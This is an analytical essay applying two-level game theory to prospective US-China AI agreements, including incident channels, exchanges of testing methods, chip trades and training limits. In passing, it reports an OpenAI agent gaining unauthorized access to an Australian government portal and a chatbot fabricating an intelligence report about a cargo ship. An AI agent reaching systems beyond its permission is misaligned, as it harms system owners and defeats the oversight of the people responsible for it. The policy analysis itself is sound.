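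Americans also punish presidents who promise to stay out of a foreign war and then enter it, though less than those who threaten force and then back down. But Bearce and Cook (2015) describe the results as mixed in experiments that looked beyond military crises to international commitments in general.

Chaudoin's result suggests that voters could punish a president for breaking his word on an AI agreement, since few have firm opinions about incident thresholds or testing methods, but they would have to hear about it first. *Trade Policy is Back in the News* (Guisinger 2021) notes that American politicians who promised more protection from imports and didn't deliver used to lose few votes, arguably because the North American Free Trade Agreement got little attention after it passed. Trade later became prominent but also partisan, and voters who increasingly took their views from their party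 had less reason to turn against its leader. In *Trade Attitudes in the Wild*, Kertzer and his coauthors tracked what Americans read online over 13 months and found that, even with trade more prominent, most came across relatively little news about it.

Technical AI terms probably get even less attention. *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* argues that only interest groups and people who follow the subject closely pay attention to an obscure issue, and that the general public joins them as the issue becomes prominent. For the incident channel, the smaller audience is roughly the ratifiers in Washington plus some journalists.

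If Washington kept quiet about an incident it had promised to report, almost nobody at home would know, whereas a missed tariff deadline is public. Beijing could reveal the breach if it found out, but many Americans would discount the accusation, and some might be glad that their government had kept American secrets. A simple public promise, such as keeping nuclear weapons under human control, is easier to understand, and abandoning it openly would probably do a leader more political damage, although outsiders would struggle to detect a secret violation of that too.

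No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have asked Americans or Chinese how they would judge a leader who broke an AI agreement, accepted weaker terms than he had publicly demanded, or dropped a threat over chips. A useful study would tell respondents in both countries about the same agreement, and vary whether the leader kept it and whether the news came from their own government, the opposition or the other country. It should include legislative staff and technical officials as well as the public. A review by Kertzer of 162 pairs of matched experiments on elites and ordinary citizens found that scholars tend to exaggerate the differences between the two groups, so results from the public may be a tolerable guide to elite opinion until someone runs such a study. There is little reason to assume the same of Chinese officials, because their careers depend on one man.

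### Washington and Beijing compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Can people at home see the leader back down? | Usually, if the press or Congress takes an interest; much less for a secret or technical promise | Only partly; the government controls most of the news |
| Who can punish him? | Voters, the opposition, his own party, committees in Congress | Senior party and military figures in principle; nationalist crowds in extreme cases |
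| How can he escape? | Vague wording, new information, a party that follows him | The same excuses, plus censorship and purges |
| What can the other government observe? | Polls, votes, hearings and press criticism | Official media, permitted or forbidden protests, and occasional personnel changes |

The American system is more likely to expose a broken promise, but this doesn't mean that breaking one would hurt Trump much personally. He can't run for president again, and the harm to his party depends on whether voters still remember the issue at the next election. A first-term president who had campaigned on an AI agreement would have more to lose.

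Xi has no election to fear and can do more than Trump to hide a retreat, so the prospect of punishment at home gives Washington little reason to trust him on AI. Washington could still have other reasons to trust him. Xi may want the agreement itself, for instance because he fears losing control of AI, or he may value his reputation with foreign governments that will decide whether to deal with him again.

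The separate readouts make escape easier for both leaders, since each can later say that he kept the promise in his own government's version.

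## Getting a deal approved and keeping it

When no version of a deal would be approved in both countries, negotiators can change what the ratifiers are deciding on or reduce the number of people who have to decide. Every method has drawbacks, some of which appear only after the leaders have signed.

### Side payments and New START

A side payment is a benefit, outside a deal's main terms, that a negotiator gives someone in return for consent. Putnam argues that negotiators should judge such a payment by how much it raises the chance of approval, not by its overall value to the recipient's country. A trade concession helps if it wins over an undecided legislator, but it is wasted on a committed free trader who would have voted yes anyway. Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators during the fight over the Panama Canal treaties.

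Barack Obama made a much larger payment in 2010 to win Senate approval of New START, the nuclear arms treaty with Russia. His party's caucus had 58 senators by the time of the vote, so he needed nine Republicans if everyone voted. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican, wanted the government to modernize the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The administration had planned to spend about $80 billion on this over ten years, and in November it raised the figure to about $85 billion. Two days before the vote, Obama repeated the promise in a letter to four senators who oversaw the relevant budgets. The two Republicans among them, Lamar Alexander and Thad Cochran, voted for the treaty along with 11 other Republicans, but Kyl voted against it even though he had got most of what he asked for.

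It is hard to say how many votes the money won. The military's leaders and several former Republican secretaries of state supported the treaty, so some of the thirteen might have voted for it anyway. Obama's officials also believed that the laboratories needed some of the money, so the promise was a smaller concession than the total suggests.

The payment was itself a promise, and the funding soon fell short. For the 2012 budget year, Congress gave the weapons program about $7.2 billion of the $7.6 billion that Obama had requested. For the next year, Obama asked for less than his 2010 plan had called for, and Republicans accused him of breaking his word. By then they could not take back their votes for the treaty. The weapons programs have nevertheless outlasted the treaty, which ended in February 2026.

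*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) offers a reason why Obama had to concede so much. A dovish president can win the endorsement of well-informed legislators to overcome the credibility problem that Goldfien describes, but they can demand concessions in return. A hawk needs the endorsement less and should have to concede less to get it.

Small side payments could help win approval for the incident channel. Senators who worry about leaking secrets might accept the channel more readily if the intelligence committees received a report on every message sent. More money for the government's model testers, whom the channel needs anyway, would please members of Congress who think the government knows too little about American models. In Beijing, a seat in the office that runs the channel might matter more to a regulator than any foreign concession.

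Leaders can also help each other at home. Putnam points out that a popular foreign counterpart is easier to make a deal with, because his ratifiers will accept more from him. The September 2026 summit produced some help of this kind that required little of either side. The second item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is that the two countries support each other in hosting the APEC and G20 summits.

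### Trading one issue for another

In the invented incident-channel example, Washington's ratifiers needed rules at 60 or above and Beijing's would accept nothing above 55, so no deal on the channel alone could pass in both countries.

Now suppose the United States adds a trade concession. It is worth 8 points to the Chinese ratifiers, so they will accept rules up to 55 + 8 = 63. The American ratifiers lose 2 points from it, so they now need at least 60 + 2 = 62. Deals from 62 to 63 can pass in both countries. If the two leaders value the concession in the same way as their ratifiers, Nash's rule gives 62. The US leader ends up 40 points better off than with no agreement, and China's leader 26.

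The original gap was 5 points, so a concession can close it only if the Chinese ratifiers gain at least 5 points more from it than the American ratifiers lose. The gain also has to go to the ratifiers who set the limit. If the 8 points go to Chinese exporters, but a security agency is the ratifier that refuses anything above 55, the limit stays at 55.

Putnam describes a more ambitious kind of trade, which he calls synergistic linkage. Suppose most people at home oppose freeing oil prices, but some of them would accept it in return for more jobs in export industries. Domestic politics alone can't produce that bargain, because the jobs depend on faster growth abroad. A leader who gets foreign governments to stimulate their economies can offer it, giving people at home a new option without changing their preferences.

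The more issues a package contains, the more agencies want a say in it. Putnam warns that the agency that cares most about an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If each agency sets the terms for its own issue, foreign ratifiers will almost certainly reject the package. An AI package would have the same problem if Commerce dictated the chip terms and the intelligence agencies dictated the disclosure terms.

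### Chips for safety

The obvious trade on AI, American chips for Chinese safety commitments, is a weaker bargain than it looks. Congress is close to barring the president from offering the best chips, and Beijing rationed the second-tier ones when Washington offered them.

A chip concession can also widen the gap. Many American ratifiers believe that advanced chips strengthen China's military, so they would see the concession as a large loss. If they counted it as a loss of 10 points and the Chinese ratifiers still counted it as a gain of 8, the limits would move to 70 and 63, and the gap would grow from 5 points to 7. Chips are also handed over once, while safety commitments have to be kept for years. After receiving the chips, the Chinese government could lose interest in sending warnings, and Washington could not take the chips back.

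A deal that explicitly traded chips for incident warnings could also let a quarrel over chips stop the safety talks. China has suspended useful talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it suspended climate talks with the United States and canceled several military meetings. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. None of these talks had been part of a bargain over Taiwan. An explicit trade would give Beijing a much better excuse to withhold incident warnings whenever Washington tightened its chip controls.

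AI and trade are already close together organizationally, since the September round of AI talks took place within the two countries' trade consultations. So far the AI talks have continued despite the chip disputes. On 20 October, China's commerce ministry condemned an American order that told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. It said in the same statement that it hoped Washington would make good use of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). On 17 November the ministry threatened countermeasures over the new American rule on remote access to chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi still met two days later. Bessent said afterward, in the interview carried by AsiaOne, that competition over AI would not affect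 their understanding on military AI.

These are only two disputes in two months, and nobody has confirmed that the November round of the dialogue took place. But they offer some support for keeping the incident channel separate from any bargain. Governments most need a warning line when relations are bad, which is also when a linked bargain is most likely to collapse.

### Lighter forms and vaguer words

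Leaders can bypass ratifiers by making a political commitment instead of a treaty. But this doesn't persuade the ratifiers, who may try to undo the commitment later, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal (discussed below).

Vague wording keeps the ratifiers' support but lets each side approve something different. Suppose that, with the earlier limits of 60 and 55, the two governments sign a text that could mean anything from 50 to 65. Washington tells its ratifiers that the text means 60, and Beijing tells its own that it means 55. Both groups approve, but the five-point gap remains and will resurface when the first serious incident forces officials to decide what they promised.

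The two names for the dialogue in the September 2026 texts are a harmless example, because nothing in the dialogue depends on the name. Trump could use the name he prefers, and Chinese officials didn't have to adopt an American president's vocabulary.

American officials have also described the dialogue's purpose to suit their own side. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Kratsios can tell skeptics in Congress that the dialogue has nothing to do with the central role Beijing wants for the United Nations, while Chinese diplomats can tell other countries that it is a step toward that role.

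The missing definition of an "incident" is more dangerous. Stan reports that before the summit, Washington had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Bessent later spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, according to EconoTimes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. An American official could reasonably call this a matter for Australia, while a Chinese official could reasonably say that the channel is meant for exactly this kind of break-in.

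Beijing already accuses Washington of breaking promises that outsiders cannot check. When the Commerce Department issued its November rule on remote access, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said such practices "run counter to the common understandings" between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The published list of eight results from September contains no promise about chips. Guo may have meant something the leaders said in private, or only the general goal of a stable relationship.

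Ambiguity can still last a long time. In the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the English text "acknowledges" China's position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, a verb that usually means "recognize." Carter's officials told senators that only the English wording bound the United States. The two countries have maintained relations since then while continuing to argue over what Washington accepted. The ambiguity has lasted partly because neither government had to do anything on a particular day that would reveal which reading was right, as they would have to with an incident channel.

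### Pressure from abroad

Foreign pressure sometimes changes minds at home, which Putnam calls reverberation. In 1978, one reluctant German came to support the stimulus because even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organization of central bankers, had endorsed it. Other Germans had wanted the stimulus all along and found the pressure useful.

Negotiators can also approach the other side's ratifiers directly. When the International Monetary Fund (IMF) demanded austerity from Italy in 1977, unions and left-wing parties objected. The IMF's negotiator met with them and added long-term investment and economic recovery to the proposal without dropping the short-term demands. The Italian Communists supported the revised version until the party's factions quarreled.

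Pressure can also harden opinion, and Putnam expects this more often when the pressure comes from a country seen as an adversary. His examples of successful pressure come mostly from allies and concern economics. A US senator who hears that Beijing wants a limit on AI training is likely to ask what China would gain from it.

In 2026 people in both countries reacted this way to warnings that didn't come from the other government. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that slowing advanced AI would require cooperation with China, and Chinese state-backed media described his warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports both reactions, and also that the rhetoric has since cooled.

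A message from a body that neither side suspects should therefore help more. Quek and Johnston's Chinese respondents found UN mediation a better reason for restraint than an American threat. For AI, the closest equivalent to the central bankers might be a technical panel with both American and Chinese researchers. But officials in each capital would still have to believe that their own researchers weren't being naive.

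### Can a hawk make peace more cheaply?

People often say that only Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have gone to China in 1972. The underlying claim is that a hawk loses less public support than a dove by conciliating a rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of voters approve of a hawkish president who leaves policy toward a rival alone, and 55 percent approve if he makes a conciliatory offer. For a dovish president, the figures are 58 and 43 percent. The offer lowers the hawk's approval by 5 points and the dove's by 15, so the hawk loses 10 points less.

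Experimental evidence supports the saying. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found in a series of survey experiments that hawks are better placed at home to begin reconciliation. Voters had more confidence in reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see a hawk who did so as a moderate. Hawks kept their advantage even when the attempt failed. This matters for AI because nobody can be sure that an incident channel will work, and a leader may hesitate to back something that could fail publicly.

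A hawkish leader can use this advantage only so often, because each conciliatory step weakens the reputation that made it politically possible. Kreps and colleagues note that if hawks regularly made peace, the word "hawk" would lose its meaning.

A hawk may also be at a disadvantage abroad, because a government that has spent years listening to the hawk's threats may suspect that an offer is a trick. *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks 2022) argues that this disadvantage could offset the hawk's advantage at home, since the offer succeeds only if the rival responds well. A more substantial gesture should help to convince the rival, but it would also make the offer harder to defend at home.

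Trump only partly fits the theory. His tariffs gave him a hawkish reputation on trade with China, but he also opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes him holding hands with Xi and praising their "very special relationship." A voter who thinks Trump likes Xi will learn little about a deal from his support for it. The hawks in Congress seem to have drawn this conclusion on chips, since they are writing the limits into law.

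On AI itself he is much closer to a Nixon. He has opposed strong regulation and ridiculed the most serious fears about the technology, so people who share his views would have reason to reconsider if he said some danger required an agreement. His endorsement should therefore help most with Americans who doubt that AI is dangerous and less with those who doubt that China can be trusted, though an AI agreement needs support from both groups.

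### When ratifiers refuse a signed deal

Even a popular leader can sign a deal and then be unable to carry it out because of opposition at home. Putnam calls this involuntary defection and cites two examples. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a rule that raised tariffs on some imported chemicals by basing them on American prices, but Congress never approved the change. A few years later, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, promised Nixon limits on textile exports and couldn't deliver them.

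Negotiators sign such deals because they are guessing at the ratifiers' limits, and even a sensible guess can turn out badly. Suppose Beijing is making a final offer on the incident channel. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the Senate's minimum is 60 and a 30 percent chance that it is 75. As before, China's leader gains 80 − *x* from a deal at *x*.

| Beijing's offer | Chance that the Senate approves | Gain for China's leader if it does | Expected gain |
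|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 20 | 14 |
| 75 | 100% | 5 | 5 |

Beijing does best to offer 60. The Senate rejects that offer three times in ten, although a deal at 75 would have passed and left both leaders better off than no agreement. Beijing would still offer 60 even if it thought the chance that the Senate's minimum was 60 was only a little above 25 percent. At exactly 25 percent, its expected gain from offering 60 would be 0.25 × 20 = 5, the same as its gain from a deal at 75.

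The US leader may know that the minimum is really 75, but telling Beijing so won't help much, because he would say the same thing if it were 60. A deal at 75 is worth 55 to him, and a deal at 60 only 40. Beijing would change its offer if China's leader stood to lose more than 30 points from a failed vote, perhaps because he had staked his prestige on the deal. The gamble on 60 would then be worth less to him than the safe 5. Leaders who have staked a lot of prestige on a summit may therefore make better offers, though they also become easier to exploit.

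In Iida's 1996 model of involuntary defection, this kind of uncertainty is the main explanation for failed ratification. He also found that some apparent remedies can make the problem worse. For example, suppose a rejected deal can be renegotiated. If senators expect Beijing to treat a rejection as proof that their minimum is 75, a Senate that would accept 60 has a reason to vote no and wait for the better offer. Asking ratifiers in advance has the same weakness, because a senator whose true minimum is 60 gains by telling a pollster that it is 75. Negotiators should treat private assurances and warnings from Congress with some suspicion, since both may be attempts to influence the terms.

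Congress responded to the American Selling Price episode with a 1974 trade law that guaranteed future trade deals a yes-or-no vote. The law also set up committees of private companies and other interests to advise the negotiators. Putnam thinks this won over some of the interest groups because they saw what their demands would do to the talks. An AI equivalent might bring the laboratories into drafting the incident rules. This would slow the work down and give the laboratories a chance to weaken the rules, but they could not later claim that the government had promised something they were unable to do.

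### An American reversal

In July 2015 the United States, Iran and five other powers agreed to limit Iran's nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Obama treated the agreement as a political commitment because the Senate would not have approved it as a treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote. Congress gave itself a chance to reject the deal anyway. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two fewer than needed, so the deal survived even though a majority of the Senate opposed it.

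Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Iran stayed within them for another year and then began to exceed them.

The Iran nuclear deal does not fit neatly into Putnam's categories of voluntary and involuntary defection. Trump left voluntarily, since he could have kept the agreement. But Obama had not broken his word; he had lacked the power to bind his successor, and to Tehran the result looked much like a failed ratification, delayed by three years. Obama could make the deal in 2015 because it was not a treaty, which also made it easy for Trump to leave in 2018. Even a treaty might not have stopped Trump, since presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. But a deal that could win 67 Senate votes would have had many more defenders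 in his party.

### A Chinese shortfall

On 15 January 2020 the two countries signed the "phase one" trade deal, which ended the escalation of Trump's first trade war. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, found that China bought about 58 percent of the total it had committed to, and so none of the additional $200 billion.

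Beijing had some good excuses for missing the targets. The pandemic stopped most tourism and student travel, which counted as American service exports. Oil prices collapsed in 2020, and because the targets were set in dollars, each barrel counted for less. The targets were also extremely ambitious, even for a normal economy.

China's purchases partly show whether it was unable or unwilling to meet its commitments. It reached 83 percent of its commitment for farm goods, a sector in which state companies do much of the buying. This suggests that Beijing tried where it could give orders. But state companies also dominate energy imports, and there China reached only 37 percent, which low prices in 2020 can't fully explain. Aircraft purchases are even harder to judge. Regulators around the world had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes. American regulators cleared it to fly again in November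 2020, while Chinese regulators took another year. They may have been more cautious, or Beijing may have found a delay convenient.

The Biden administration kept the existing tariffs but did not use the deal's dispute procedure to impose new penalties. Its restraint is understandable, since punishing China for missing impossible targets would have done little to make the next deal work.

### Inability or cheating?

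A partner can judge an excuse for a broken promise by looking first at what the other government did before breaking it. A president who sends a bill to Congress, argues for it publicly and loses has shown that he tried. If he never sent the bill, he may have been glad to see the promise fail. A government that truly can't deliver also has reason to say so early and offer something else, because it wants the partner to keep dealing with it, while a government that is cheating will usually say nothing for as long as it can.

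The partner can also check how much control the government had over the areas where it failed, as with China's purchases of farm goods and energy. Failures mainly in areas where it has little control suggest that it was unable to comply. Cheating is more likely if the failures occur where it has the most control or gains the most from breaking the promise.

These methods work poorly for AI, because private companies run the most advanced systems and would usually be the first to learn of an incident. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing has decided to conceal its incidents. An honest Beijing would still miss a quarter of them, because a company or regulator had been slow to report. Washington then learns of an incident that China never reported. The chance that Beijing is concealing incidents is now

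0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 50 percent.

If an honest Beijing missed only 5 percent of incidents, the same silence would raise the chance to 83 percent. The weaker a government's control over its laboratories, the less its partner can learn from a missed warning. A dishonest government can also use weak control as an excuse for failing to warn.

The same calculation applies when the United States is silent. Washington depends largely on voluntary cooperation from American AI companies, so it could really not know what had happened inside one of them. Chinese officials might find this hard to believe because these companies work closely with the US government. American officials would probably be just as skeptical if Beijing said it had lost track of a Chinese company.

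Weak verification makes this problem worse, because a partner has to discover a failure before it can judge it. Customs services in both countries count soybeans. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and New START allowed each side to inspect the other up to 18 times a year. But the evidence of an AI incident may consist of records on one company's computers, and an inspector who read them could also learn how the model works.

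Governments have handled ambiguous evidence before by setting up a private channel for asking about it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a standing commission in which each could ask the other to explain apparent violations of their missile agreements. The commission cleared up some complaints but made no progress on others. From 1983 American officials objected to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit until 1989 that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Americans had satellite photographs of the radar throughout the dispute, whereas a similar commission for AI would have to rely mostly on what each government was willing to show it.

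## Which AI agreements could pass in both countries

Governments have discussed, or outsiders have proposed, at least seven kinds of AI agreement between the United States and China. The table below lists the legal form each would probably take, who could stop it, and who would lose from it.

| Agreement | Likely legal form | Ratifiers in Washington | Ratifiers in Beijing | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
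| Incident channel | Political commitment | President, agencies that staff the line, AI laboratories | Xi, Cyberspace Administration, security services | Officials and companies that must admit failures |
| Exchange of testing methods | Political commitment, with export licenses for some material | President, Commerce, intelligence agencies | Xi, Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry | Agencies that guard secret tests |
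| Human control over nuclear and major military decisions | Political commitment | President, Defense Department | Xi, the military | Nobody on nuclear weapons; otherwise, developers of autonomous weapons |
| Joint action against criminals and terrorists | Political commitment, plus police arrangements | President, Justice Department, intelligence agencies | Xi, police and state security ministries | Developers of open models, if it restricts releases |
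| Chips for safety commitments | Export licenses in return for a political commitment | President, Commerce, Congress | Xi, economic planners | US officials who fear military use; Chinese chipmakers |
| Verified limits on training or capability | Treaty or agreement approved by both houses, plus a statute | President, Congress, AI laboratories | Xi, the legislature's Standing Committee, security services | AI laboratories and chipmakers |
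| Halt to superintelligence | Article II treaty, plus a statute | President, two-thirds of the senators present, the House for the statute | Xi, the legislature's Standing Committee, the military | Most of the AI industry |

The estimates in the next table are for early December 2026, and they are less certain for Beijing than for Washington.

| Agreement | No-agreement outcome | Likely overlap | What would enlarge it |
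|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Improvised calls between embassies and trade officials | Yes, for short warnings | An agreed list of facts to report |
| Exchange of testing methods | Separate testing and more bans on each other's models | Yes, for unclassified methods | Starting with tests that are already public |
| Human control over military decisions | Humans stay in charge of nuclear weapons anyway; other uses of AI spread | Yes on nuclear weapons; elsewhere only for vague wording | A shared definition of a "major" operation |
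| Joint action against misuse | Separate investigations | Probably, for warnings and police work | A crime with victims in both countries |
| Chips for safety commitments | Controls stay, and China builds its own chips | Probably none | A failure in Chinese chipmaking and a waiver from Congress |
| Verified limits | The race continues | Probably none | Inspections that don't expose secrets; a serious incident |
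| Halt to superintelligence | The race continues | None | A belief among ratifiers that the race will probably end in disaster |

### Warnings and testing methods

The incident channel has the widest overlap because its mild form requires little of anyone. It also has a precedent in the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, which took effect without a Senate vote. But an AI incident is harder to identify than a nuclear detonation. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for an AI incident, so one of them could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

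Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a Chinese commentary that draws on CNN's reporting, describes an AI error that nearly caused a confrontation in spring 2026. An intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot, which produced a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN. The channel might not have covered this error, because no model had escaped or attacked anything, and American officers would have been unlikely to tell Beijing about it. An agreement that could pass in both countries would therefore probably cover accidents that spread across borders, but not embarrassing mistakes that one government can hide.

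An exchange of testing methods would require slightly more of both governments. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed that the two governments compare ways of red teaming AI models, or deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They point out that Washington and Moscow worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques during the Cold War. Some methods are much easier to share than others. A test of whether an AI agent follows instructions reveals little sensitive information, but a test of whether a model can break into a power grid may reveal which flaws the testers know about. Intelligence agencies would therefore want a say in whether to share it.

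Some American companies now have more to lose if the US and China reach no agreement. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) expected that without cooperation each country would ban the other's most capable models. Part of this happened in October, when Washington told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models and would lose from a wider ban, so they have reason to support the talks.

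MacCarthy's own remedy goes well beyond an exchange. A neutral body would set safety standards, auditors would test models against them, and American companies that host Chinese open models would have to check that the models had passed. Congress would probably have to legislate for this, and Chinese developers would have to accept American certificates, so the overlap is much smaller than for an exchange.

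The United States and China could work more quietly through the joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a student prize essay, recommends this because engineers from both countries already draft standards there. They could agree on how to measure a dangerous AI ability without a vote in either capital. However, a technical standard binds nobody until a law or contract requires it.

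### Exchange or mutual limits?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to remain an exchange of this kind. They disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who has written that the dialogue's goals should include some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities." McGuire would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and doesn't think this would rule out cooperation on safety. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, rejects arms control but thinks the governments could agree on red lines for subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft.

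MacCarthy and Schonander think even red lines are too much for now. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each government explains what it has learned and then does what it considers right for its own reasons. Limits could come later, after regular contact had built some trust.

The disagreement depends partly on whether each country would take safety measures on its own once it knew about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses 3 points from the delay when it runs a long safety test before release, but avoids 5 points of expected damage. The country gains 2 points by testing, whatever the other does, so it only needs to learn how to test, and an exchange of methods is enough.

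Now suppose the test saves the country only 2 points at home but also saves the other country 2 points, because a dangerous model could do damage in both. A country that tests alone loses 1 point (2 − 3). If both test, each gains 1 (2 + 2 − 3). Both governments already know what to do, so better information doesn't solve this problem. Each needs a promise from the other before testing is worthwhile, and McGuire's mutual constraints would supply one.

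A laboratory probably has its own reasons to stop thieves from stealing a model, but fewer reasons to delay a release while a rival catches up. MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about what can pass in 2027, because an exchange contains almost nothing for ratifiers to object to. But an exchange can't make either country do anything it finds burdensome. If the main danger comes from racing, their version would leave most of that danger in place.

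### Human control over military decisions

Neither government had to give anything up for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy rather than whether to follow it.

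Agreement on other military uses is harder. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not rule out weapons that select their own targets after launch. The Pentagon has also resisted outside limits on how it uses AI. China Focus notes that it banned Anthropic's Claude after the company demanded guarantees about military use. In February 2026, 35 countries backed a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

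A promise to involve a human in every "major" military operation could pass, because a person already approves nearly all of them. But both militaries would probably object if a person had to approve each strike by an autonomous drone.

### Criminals and terrorists

Both governments have named misuse of AI by others as a shared problem. After the Beijing summit, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. *Always under human control* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, according to the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The two countries' police also have some experience working together. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit listed drugs and illegal immigration among the subjects of their cooperation. The two governments could add AI-enabled fraud without either legislature's approval.

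Cyberattacks would be harder to agree on, because someone the US government considers a criminal may work for the Chinese government. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Neither government is likely to help investigate its own hackers.

Open models are another obstacle. Almost all Chinese models are open, so anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Keeping the most dangerous ones from terrorists would mean not releasing them openly. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press for this in the talks, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to make Chinese companies less competitive. But MacCarthy also reported in July that China was moving toward closing its most capable models for its own security. If it does, it would give up little more by promising Washington to keep them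 closed.

### Chips and limits on training

Few of the people closest to the talks defend trading chips for safety commitments. McGuire agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that export controls should stay out of the dialogue. Huxiu reported that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that chip controls were not on the agenda. Congress and China's own chip policy are also obstacles to such a trade.

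Negotiators could limit training in two ways. They could freeze each country at its present level, but Beijing would object because this would preserve the American lead. If they instead set a common ceiling above today's best models, Chinese developers could catch up, so Washington would object. Both objections weaken as the gap narrows, except among ratifiers who expect to pull ahead. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 rating points, enough to win about 55 percent of direct comparisons.

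The two countries would also have to detect cheating quickly. Suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each country and a year of racing is worth 1. A country that secretly trains a bigger model while the other complies gets 5 points a year until it is discovered, after which both race permanently. Each country values next year 70 percent as much as this year. Complying forever is then worth 10 points in total, while cheating is worth about 7.3 if it is discovered after one year and about 10.1 if it is discovered after two. A country therefore gains by cheating only if it can hide it for at least two years.

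| Strategy | Total value |
|---|---|
| Comply every year | 3 / 0.3 = 10 |
| Cheat, with discovery after one year | 5 + 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 7.3 |
| Cheat, with discovery after two years | 5 + 3.5 + 0.49 / 0.3 ≈ 10.1 |

The limit holds if inspectors find a breach within a year, but narrowly fails if they take two years. The technology changes so fast that a delay of a few months could break a real agreement.

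The China Focus essay is more hopeful about supervision. It estimates that about two dozen organizations in the two countries do the most advanced AI work, and their chief executives "can be summoned by name," whereas American trade controls had to reach some 50,000 exporters. This is a good argument that inspectors would know where to look, but a few rich companies can also organize easily against a limit. The essay itself warns that open models are spreading the technology beyond this group.

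### A halt to superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training and track AI chips to check compliance.

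A treaty to halt AI development would currently have no chance in either capital, but ratifiers could come to support one without changing their values. Suppose a senator rates the harm from a halt at 10 points and the harm from a disaster at 100. If the treaty removed all the risk, she should support it once she put the chance of disaster above 10 percent. If cheating meant that it removed only half the risk, that threshold would rise to 20 percent. Campaigners can therefore win votes with better evidence of danger or with better inspections.

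### Does the theory fit the record?

Two-level theory explains fairly well why the governments could reach the agreements of 2024 and 2026. The nuclear statement repeated existing policy, and the dialogue and the incident channel imposed no losses on anyone who could have blocked them.

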